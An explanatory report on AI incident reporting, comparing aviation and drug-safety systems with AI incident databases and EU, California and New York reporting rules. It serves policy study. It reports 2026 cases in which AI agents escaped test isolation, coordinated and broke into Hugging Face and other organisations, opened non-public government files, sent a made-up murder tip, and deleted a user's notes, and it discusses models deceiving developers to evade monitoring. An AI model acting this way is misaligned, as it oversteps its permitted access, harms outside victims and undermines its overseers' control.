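# What AI incident reports can show about the risk of catastrophe

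## Incident reporting and the question it is asked about AI

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of accidents, malfunctions and close calls so that others can learn from them. Airlines, hospitals, railways, drug makers and nuclear plants have done it for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares the systems of nine such industries in the United States to draw lessons for a similar system for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots and software agents. The uses it lists for the reports are mostly modest: preventing a repeat of an accident, spotting a risk nobody had thought of, checking whether a safeguard works, and pricing insurance.

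Advocates of AI incident reporting often have the more ambitious aim of preventing a catastrophe. *AI incident reporting*, a paper by Shaffer Shane for the British non-profit Centre for Long-Term Resilience, proposes a national system partly to identify "early warnings of larger-scale harms that could arise in future". The idea is that smaller failures will come before a catastrophe, and that someone will collect and read the reports of them in time to act.

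Much AI policy depends on whether that is right. Some people want lawmakers to wait for observed evidence of serious harm before regulating, and they expect incident reports to provide it. Their critics doubt that the evidence would come in time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, argues that evidence should include modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. It also recommends a reporting system.

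### The terms, in one kitchen

In a block of flats with gas hobs, a tenant burns her hand while cooking. This is an *incident* because harm has occurred. Another tenant turns a knob, the flame fails to catch, and gas flows until he smells it and opens a window. This is a *near miss* because nobody was hurt but somebody easily could have been. It is also a *precursor* because it goes part of the way along a causal path to a catastrophe, in which a spark ignites the escaping gas and the explosion brings down the building. Burning a hand is not a step on such a path, however many tenants do it.

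Two more terms concern counting. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the tenants cook 73,000 meals in a year, that gas escapes unlit during 50 of them, and that the landlord hears about 5. The 73,000 meals are the *exposure*, the amount of use in which the event could have happened. The *reporting rate* is the share of events that reached the landlord, here 5 in 50, or 10%. What arrives in his file is the product of three quantities:

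reports received = exposure × chance of the event per meal × reporting rate

The landlord sees only the reports. If he divides his 5 reports by 73,000 meals, he gets one escape in 14,600 meals, when the true rate is one in 1,460. If 10 reports arrive the next year, the hobs may be getting worse, or a notice asking tenants to report escapes may have doubled the reporting rate while the kitchens stayed just as safe.

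In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it, for instance by entering a computer without permission. A catastrophe is harm at or above the scale named in laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), such as 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Usage elsewhere varies. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, and noted in July 2025 that no consensus definition existed. Near misses are worth keeping separate from incidents because a person who escaped injury, unlike one who was injured, may have no reason to complain.

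### How pilots report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit Mount Weather on its approach to Dulles airport, outside Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United crew and air traffic control had misunderstood each other in the same way, and the plane narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

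The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, and NASA runs it, so the agency that can punish a pilot does not hold the pilot's report. Anyone involved in flight operations may submit a report. In a breakdown from NASA (2021), airline flight crew sent 52.9% of the reports, private and other general-aviation pilots 21.4%, cabin crew 8.4% and controllers 4.4%.

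People report partly because it protects them. Under the rule quoted in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine a reporter or suspend their licence over a violation if it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the reporter has had no other violation in the previous five years and files within ten days. The FAA may not ask NASA who wrote a report, and NASA may not disclose the reporter's identity to the FAA.

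Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event, choose the ones that deserve full analysis, sometimes telephone the reporter, and then remove the names and destroy the originals. When a report describes a hazard that still exists, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, since NASA has no authority to do so. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while they wait, that ran in one direction on pilots' charts and the other on controllers' charts. The FAA office responsible confirmed the discrepancy and set a date for correcting it. Between 1976 and the end of 2023 the system received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 278 reports.

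### How patients and doctors report

Drug safety reporting also grew out of a disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in pregnancy around 1960, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an international programme to pool reports of suspected side effects. The programme's database, VigiBase, maintained by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, held about 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) database, long known as FAERS, held 26.3 million. In March 2026 the FDA began merging it into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System.

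These are *spontaneous reporting* systems, which, like ASRS, rely on people to send in reports. The alternative, *active surveillance*, means searching medical records or computer logs for events, whether or not anyone reports them. In the United States, FDA regulations require manufacturers to pass on the reports they receive, while patients and health professionals may report directly but don't have to. The mix of reporters varies widely between countries. Excluding Covid-19 vaccines, Panajotovikj and Mestres found that consumers sent 53.4% of the American reports, physicians 25.0% and lawyers 2.5%. In Japan's database, physicians sent 70.5%. Two populations taking the same drugs could therefore produce quite different sets of reports.

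Safety staff at the national agencies and in Uppsala look through the reports for a *signal*, a pattern strong enough to justify investigating a possible new cause of harm. They need a pattern because a single drug report seldom proves much. The United crew could explain how they had come so near the mountain, but a patient who falls ill after taking a pill usually cannot know whether the pill caused it. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that there is "no certainty" that the product caused the event. Reports are also often incomplete or duplicated. Only 60.4% of the American ones give the patient's age, and Panajotovikj and Mestres reduced the 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million by removing duplicates.

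Some AI failures are clear from a single case, while others show up only in a pattern of cases. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task (he got them back), and that incident alone was enough to show what had gone wrong. Whether a chatbot contributed to someone's mental health crisis is much harder to judge from a single case, as with the pill.

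### The public collections of AI incidents

AI incident reporting does not yet match either system in scale or in access to first-hand witnesses. Some governments have begun to require incident reports by law, but the records the public can search are mostly collections that volunteers, researchers and one international body have built from the news.

The best known collection of AI incident reports is the AI Incident Database, whose founders modeled it on incident reporting in aviation and computer security. It indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in the real world (AI Incident Database welcome page). Anyone may submit a case, and editors decide what goes in. The newest entry in early November 2026 was number 1812, an allegation from a Reuters story that Google's Gemini chatbot on a school laptop had helped a student plan a suicide attempt. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*,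 counted 148 additions from May through July. Some published totals are larger because they count press reports, and an incident can have several. A June search described in eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) returned 6,330 reports on more than 1,500 incidents. Our World in Data charts the database's annual counts in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* and cautions that they are probably too low because they rely on public media.

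The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a far bigger collection that relies far less on human readers. At the start of December 2026, its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 entries, some 600 more than twenty days earlier. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into "incidents", where harm occurred, "hazards", where it plausibly could, and everything else.

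The label "hazard" covers a wide range of entries. Those dated 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI might wipe out asset values, and a stress test by the credit rating agency Fitch after which no company had lost its rating. Neither is a near miss in any useful sense, since nothing had happened that could have gone worse. The "incident" label has problems too. One entry combines a test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, with a real breach of Canadian government systems, and a second entry from the same day seems to cover the same breach. The OECD calls the site an "automated media discourse monitor", and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) treats the data as a record of coverage.

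Press reports also miss some events. The United crew's close call in 1974 was known only inside the airline, so a collection built from the press would have missed it. Wei and Heim find that the independent databases often lack the detail that safety learning requires. An ASRS analyst can call the pilot for more information, while an editor working from a news story can perhaps call only the journalist. Wei and Heim also find that the databases have little buy-in from industry or government. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

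### Three uses of a report

How much these gaps matter depends on what the reports are for.

Noticing a new kind of failure requires less data than any other use of incident reports. It needs no exposure figure and only a few reports, provided that someone competent reads them. If there is a 10% chance that the tenants tell the landlord about any given gas leak, independently of the others, the chance that he hears of at least one in 50 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The FAA rates ASRS reports as potentially "very effective" for identifying hazards and accident precursors, although nobody verifies most of them. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025) notes that reports of suspected side effects remain the main source of signals about medicines already on the market. Reporting is much less reliable when events are few. With only two leaks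 before the explosion, the landlord's chance of hearing about either is 19%. If the tenants cannot smell the gas, they cannot report it at all, and the public is in roughly that position when an AI system misbehaves inside a company's own computers.

Measuring how often a known failure happens is harder, because it requires knowing both the exposure (how much the system is used) and the share of failures that get reported. The FAA advises against using ASRS reports for trends, and the intake figures show why. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but that doesn't mean flying became 22 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel. The reporting rate is sometimes known. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. For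 AI, the public knows neither the exposure nor the reporting rate. The OECD can show that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this measures news coverage, not how often AI causes harm. Calculating a rate of harm would require a count of how many times people used the systems and a good estimate of how many harms the news never covered.

Forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened requires information that incident reports don't contain. Even if the landlord had a perfect file, with all 50 of the year's gas escapes in it, he would have to multiply 50 by the chance that any one escape ends in an explosion to get the yearly risk. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, he should expect one explosion in 200 years. If it is 1 in 100, he should expect one every two years. The file is the same in both cases, so he has to estimate the chance from something else, such as knowledge of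 how gas builds up and what might ignite it. The file also doesn't cover a corroded main under the basement, which could destroy the building without any tenant ever having had trouble with a hob.

Aviation can narrow this gap. NASA (2017) describes ASRS as a system that "focuses on precursors to the most severe events", and its analysts can recognise many precursors because investigators have traced real crashes back to them. The crash of Flight 514 showed what the United crew's misunderstanding could lead to. Nobody has yet investigated an AI catastrophe, so people who read AI incident reports have to rely largely on theory to decide which near misses could lead to one.

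## Deciding which events must be reported

Whoever writes a reporting rule has to decide which events matter before any reports arrive. Suppose the landlord tells his tenants to report every kitchen injury, and in one year 30 tenants burn themselves and gas escapes unlit 50 times without hurting anyone (these numbers are invented too). If every tenant obeys, he receives 30 reports of burns and none of gas, and no later analysis can recover the 50 escapes from them. If he asks for gas escapes instead, he gets 50 reports of precursors but learns nothing about burns, which his tenants may care about more.

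Lawmakers have mostly written rules of the first kind for AI, even where they wanted early warning. The opening findings of California's frontier AI law, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". But the law's definition of an incident leaves out most events that could show such a risk emerging.

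### What the rules count

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others and finds that it is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

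Two articles of the Act require companies to report incidents that meet the definition. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Their makers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose makers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives more detailed rules for companies that sign it, with deadlines of two to 15 days. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that is not in the Act's definition.

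California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and recognises four kinds:

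1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

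Only the fourth clause can require a report before anyone is hurt. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the first clause would not apply until somebody was injured. The second clause is stricter still. The law reserves "catastrophic risk" for harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion, so a report under this clause would describe a catastrophe that had already begun. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), from CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers state politics, calls this a high bar.

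New York lawmakers based the first draft of their RAISE Act on critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 summary of the final text.

The OECD's definition creates no legal duty, but governments use it as a reference. It resembles the EU's in requiring that harm has occurred, but it also covers harm that is not serious.

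| Rule | Who must report | Can an event count before harm occurs? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | Rarely; an infringement of rights may count without injury | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Same definition | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Yes, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
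| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Only for deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours |
| OECD definition | Nobody | No | None |

Reporting rules are less developed outside these jurisdictions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

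A wider definition of an incident does not necessarily bring in more reports. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, so its definition is wider than the OECD's. Yet it recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025, while the OECD's news-scanning monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). For a regulator who depends on mandatory reports, though, the definition determines which kinds of event can appear in the records.

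### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies and the victims disclosed a series of events in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke out of tests and entered or interfered with other people's systems. These events are about as close to precursors of a loss-of-control catastrophe as anything on the public record, so they are a good test of the reporting rules.

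The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's real systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

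At the end of July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had also got out of their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. According to Anadolu Agency's report of the announcement, the tests dated back to April, and harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

The dates of three further cases come from AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a blog commentary whose writer thinks the alarm is overdone. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI agents also made unauthorised edits on Wikimedia's sites and sent them millions of automated requests, which Wikimedia believes may have contributed to a partial outage in May. In July, an Anthropic model being tested sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder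 to a website in Philadelphia, where a spam filter caught it.

The last three columns of the table follow the wording of the rules, since no regulator's ruling is known.

| Event | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When others learned of it | EU "serious incident"? | Code's cybersecurity category? | California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Not clearly | Probably | No |
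| OpenAI agent opens Medicare portal files | Mid-2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government | Not clearly | Possibly | No |
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | Anthropic | Public on 30 July | Not clearly | Probably | No |
| OpenAI agents edit Wikimedia sites | By May | Wikimedia | Autumn | No | Possibly | No |
| Claude model sends false murder tip | July | Anthropic, on 28 September | Police told on 7 October | No | No | No |

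The entries in the code's column are uncertain partly because EU duties apply to models on the European market, and some of these agents were running inside a company's own tests. New York's law did not apply to any of the events because it had not yet taken effect.

The California column depends on the fourth clause, since none of the accounts mentions a death or an injury. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face attack meets this clause because agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to cooperate, but she would also have to show that they had deceived OpenAI itself and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false tip does not meet the clause, because the model deceived the police and the clause concerns deception of the developer. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB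 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks.

So a state official who relied only on mandatory reports could have spent the whole summer without hearing of any of these events. The public heard about them because a victim noticed or a company chose to disclose them. The state has not yet made public whether it received reports of anything else. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, that companies can have trade secrets redacted from the versions legislators see, and that the state's first summary will not appear until 2027.

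A reporting deadline also does little to shorten the time a company takes to discover an incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers it. Anthropic took at least 59 days to discover the Philadelphia tip and nine more to tell the police, so it would have met the deadline had the law covered the event. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack, and by then the victim had already gone public. Requiring companies to look for such events would reduce this delay more than a shorter deadline would. In August, OpenAI asked that the law require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass outsiders' security and compromise their confidential information, according to Engadget.

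### A test of escalation criteria on ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) asked whether criteria like these catch the incidents they should. They first wrote eight criteria of their own, drawing on rules from public health, finance, aviation and existing AI law. An assessor applies the criteria to an incident in order and labels it "escalate" if it needs an international response, "alert" if other countries should be told or helped, or "discard" if neither applies.

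The assessor first drops incidents that AI did not help to cause, then those the law excludes, such as military uses. Of the rest, the assessor immediately escalates three kinds, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. For the others, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges them together. The assessor then considers how severe the harm is on a five-point scale, how far it spreads across borders and whether it can be undone. A final criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness shared by other systems.

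The team walked ten incidents through the steps. Five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard:

- The five escalations were a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, the mass production of sexual deepfakes with xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and an effort to seed chatbots' training data with Russian propaganda.
- The alerts were an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Researchers had got into the Moltbook database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had followed, so only the near-miss criterion picked it up.
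- The discards were an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, military targeting in Gaza, and a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, and in the shooting AI was a possible means of detection and had not caused the attack.

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes, and were harder to apply to harm that builds up from many small cases. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but a single image might score only two or three on the severity scale. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 users a week, or 0.07% of the total, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but no single conversation marks the start of an incident. Both cases reached "escalate" only after the assessors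 had grouped them. Even then, neither scored a four in any one category of harm, as the written rule requires, so the assessors seem to have used some judgement that the rule does not spell out.

From this and a reading of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses that they expect to cause missed incidents. Two of them apply to the 2026 cases. The first is requiring a report only once harm is confirmed, when the developer can see only the dangerous event. If a model helps someone with a weapon, its developer may see the conversation, but any attack happens months later and elsewhere, among people who don't know about the conversation. The second is judging incidents one at a time. SB 53 counts the harm of "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding related incidents together, whereas EU financial regulation makes banks combine computer failures that share a root cause.

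The other two concern thresholds and time. "Serious harm" to health is not defined in a way that a developer could measure from its logs, while California's thresholds are measurable but so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people falls below them. Some harms also have no clear start or end date, so a rule that treated the psychological effects of chatbots as an incident would be triggered either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the way banks handle fraud, in which banks expect some losses and report unusual rises. For that to work with chatbots, companies would first have to agree on what to count, then count it continuously.

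This study is small, and it supports less than its title suggests. The same team wrote the criteria, picked the cases and judged the outcomes, with no independent standard for which results were right. All ten cases were already notable, so the study can't show whether wide criteria would overwhelm a regulator. Testing that would require applying the criteria to a few thousand ordinary failures. The points about the law are more reliable because anyone can check them against the legal text.

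### How wide the trigger should be

The argument for a wide trigger is that a regulator trying to foresee a catastrophe needs reports of the events that come before harm, and a rule that requires reports only after harm excludes them. Gomez and colleagues add that, for most kinds of AI incident, early signs are visible almost only to the developers, who have the least reason to volunteer them. In the 2026 cases, victims sometimes noticed first, but the theft of a model's weights or a model evading its monitoring would have no outside victim to complain.

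Requiring too many reports also has drawbacks. Automated monitors already generate so many alerts that checking them takes a great deal of human work, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. A vague rule would pass that work on to the state, and companies afraid of a fine might report anything that could conceivably qualify. Officials could then miss the important report among the trivial ones. The blog AI Central makes a related complaint about the press. It argues that each of the autumn's events looked much less alarming up close, and that the public never hears about the far larger number of occasions when agents work properly. This is a fair point about how often agents fail, but a weaker reason not to report an agent that has got out of its test environment, because we should expect a near miss to look harmless afterwards.

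Vague rules can also be slow to take effect. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank. The institute worries that the meaning of "critical safety incident" could also stay unsettled. A precise, narrow trigger would at least avoid this delay.

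A reporting rule can be narrow about the kind of event without requiring harm, though the two sides often argue as if the only choice were between narrow and wide. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill. The rule produces very few reports because it covers a specific disease that nobody expects to see. An AI equivalent might list stolen weights, an agent that enters an outsider's systems without permission, and a model that gets around its monitoring. This list would have captured most of the 2026 cases. It would have left out a case AI Central recounts, in which rescuers had to fetch a teenager off a mountain near Vancouver after Claude planned him a route that did not exist. That case deserves attention for other reasons, but it was not a warning sign of catastrophe.

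The number of reports such a list would produce looks manageable, at least at present. The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A small office can read dozens of reports, while NASA's aviation reporting system handles thousands a month. The number will probably grow as companies run more agents. A fixed list also covers only the dangers its writers have already thought of, and adjusting its thresholds cannot fix that. To learn about other dangers, a regulator would need some open channel, and California has the beginnings of one. Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*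 page, though the form still asks for critical safety incidents.

California may soon change its definition. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like those of the summer. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (16 November), recommends wider reporting of safety incidents and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know of events that a company has decided not to report. Ziosi (2026) likewise concludes in *Trust but Verify*, a study of the law's first year for the Carnegie Endowment, that California must make sure the government gets enough information on serious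 incidents.

The recommendations are not binding without legislation, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". The wider definition matters more for early warning than the 48-hour deadline, because a deadline applied to the present definition would speed up reports of injuries but would not have led to a report about Hugging Face.

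Whoever drafts the new definition will also have to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues say the field hasn't settled whether a regulator should count one event or many when the same failure recurs or one model causes harm in many places. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, because it had one target and one cause, or about 700, one for each agent that took part. Under the first count, the yearly total would be the same whether seven agents took part or 700.

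## Estimating how many events go unreported

Even if California widens its definition, the state will learn of only some of the events the wider definition covers, because companies will not notice every event and may not report all those they do notice. The share that goes unreported affects how likely a regulator is to learn of a precursor, and whether a rise in reports is evidence that events have become more common.

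### Six filters

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the way into a public AI incident database as a funnel with six filters. An event becomes an entry only if it gets through all of them:

1. Detection: somebody notices the harm.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
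4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition.

Each filter acts only on the events that passed the previous one, so the shares multiply. If each of the six filters passed 70% of the events that reached it, an invented and fairly high figure, about 12% (0.7⁶) would end up in the database. At 80% per filter, the share would be 26%. One bad filter can reduce the total more than several mediocre ones. If five filters passed 80% and the sixth, company disclosure, passed only 10%, about 3% of events would be recorded. Raising disclosure to 80% would then multiply the number of entries by eight, while perfecting any one of the other filters would add only 25%.

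The shares also differ by kind of event. A fatal crash of a self-driving car passes nearly every filter, because a regulator investigates it and the press covers it. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises the residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

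There is some evidence on individual filters. On detection, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The study includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so the figure shows how much the monitors miss but not how many incidents nobody notices. A survey of Finnish health workers, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, helps separate failing to recognise an event from failing to disclose it. Of the 55 respondents who had never reported a drug reaction, 43 said they would have reported one if they had recognised it. Of the 77 who had reported at least once, only about half said they always did. The figure of 43 is probably too high, because people may prefer to say that they never saw a reaction than to admit that they didn't report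 it. Still, a legal duty to report does not help with events that nobody recognised.

The capture filter depends on few people. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors send in articles they happen to read that describe an incident, rather than searching for incidents.

California's self-driving cars allow a rare check on all six filters together. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, as well as the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the self-driving entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database gained between zero and four incidents a month, while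 the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The two series barely moved together (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect), and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not raise the correlation much. Part of the mismatch arises because the database includes crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, while the state's file includes collisions too minor for the news. But anyone who relied on the news-based database would have missed three of the five shifts that the researchers' method found in the state's series, in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

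### What medicine has measured

The best estimates of underreporting come from medicine, where researchers can monitor patients intensively and then check how many of the drug reactions they find were reported. Hazell and Shakir collected 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The true figure may be higher, since intensive monitoring presumably misses some reactions too.

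Doctors in general practice reported the more serious drug reactions only somewhat more reliably than reactions overall. The median share unreported was 80% for the more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening drug reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, is hard to overlook. Yet a Canadian study found that only 4% of 674 cases over six years had reached the national programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Both groups were gravely ill, so severity can't explain the difference, which is probably due to local reporting habits.

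Alatawi and Hansen (2017), in *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, used a different method. They divided the number of reports in the FDA's database by estimates of how much Americans used each drug, then compared the result with the rate of side effects expected based on drug labels and the literature. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the side effect. For biologics (drugs made from living cells), it ranged from 0.002% to over 100%. A share above 100% means that some expected rates were too low or that some reports were duplicates or mistakes. The FDA received reports of roughly 20% to 33% of the serious events expected with biologics and with drugs whose safe dose range is narrow.

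So there is no standard factor for scaling up a count of reports. A regulator who assumed a 6% reporting rate for every statin side effect would overestimate the number of cases sevenfold for some and underestimate it several hundredfold for others.

### The chance of hearing at least once

For early warning, a regulator doesn't need the total. He needs at least one report of each kind of precursor, and the calculation is the one that gave the landlord's chances with 50 gas leaks and with two. If the reporting rate is *r* and events reach the regulator independently of one another, he misses any one event with probability 1 − *r* and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance that he hears of at least one is therefore

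1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

| Reporting rate | 2 precursors | 10 precursors | 50 precursors | Precursors needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 6% (median drug study) | 12% | 46% | 95% | 49 |
| 15% (specific serious drug reactions) | 28% | 80% | over 99% | 19 |
| 50% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% | 5 |

A fault that makes a chatbot misbehave thousands of times will come to light at almost any reporting rate. If a catastrophe has only two precursors, a regulator will probably hear of neither at the 6% reporting rate typical of medicine. Raising the rate to 50% makes almost no difference in the first case, but in the second it raises the chance of hearing about at least one precursor from 12% to 75%. Spending on better reporting therefore helps most where events are rare, which is also where it's hardest to show that anything has improved.

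The formula is optimistic in treating each event as having an independent chance of being reported. Suppose instead that all the precursors happen inside one company, which decides once whether to disclose events of that kind. If there is a 6% chance that it chooses to, the regulator has a 6% chance of hearing about them, whether there were ten or 50. Real cases lie somewhere between these two extremes. An event with an outside victim has a second route to the public, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

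The formula also ignores delay, because it gives only the chance that a report ever arrives. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into a set of 9,001 AI incidents. Where both dates were known, the date in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 485 days after. Some of these harms went on for months before anyone could have called them incidents, but a warning that takes a year to appear may be too late to use.

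### Estimating the total from two lists

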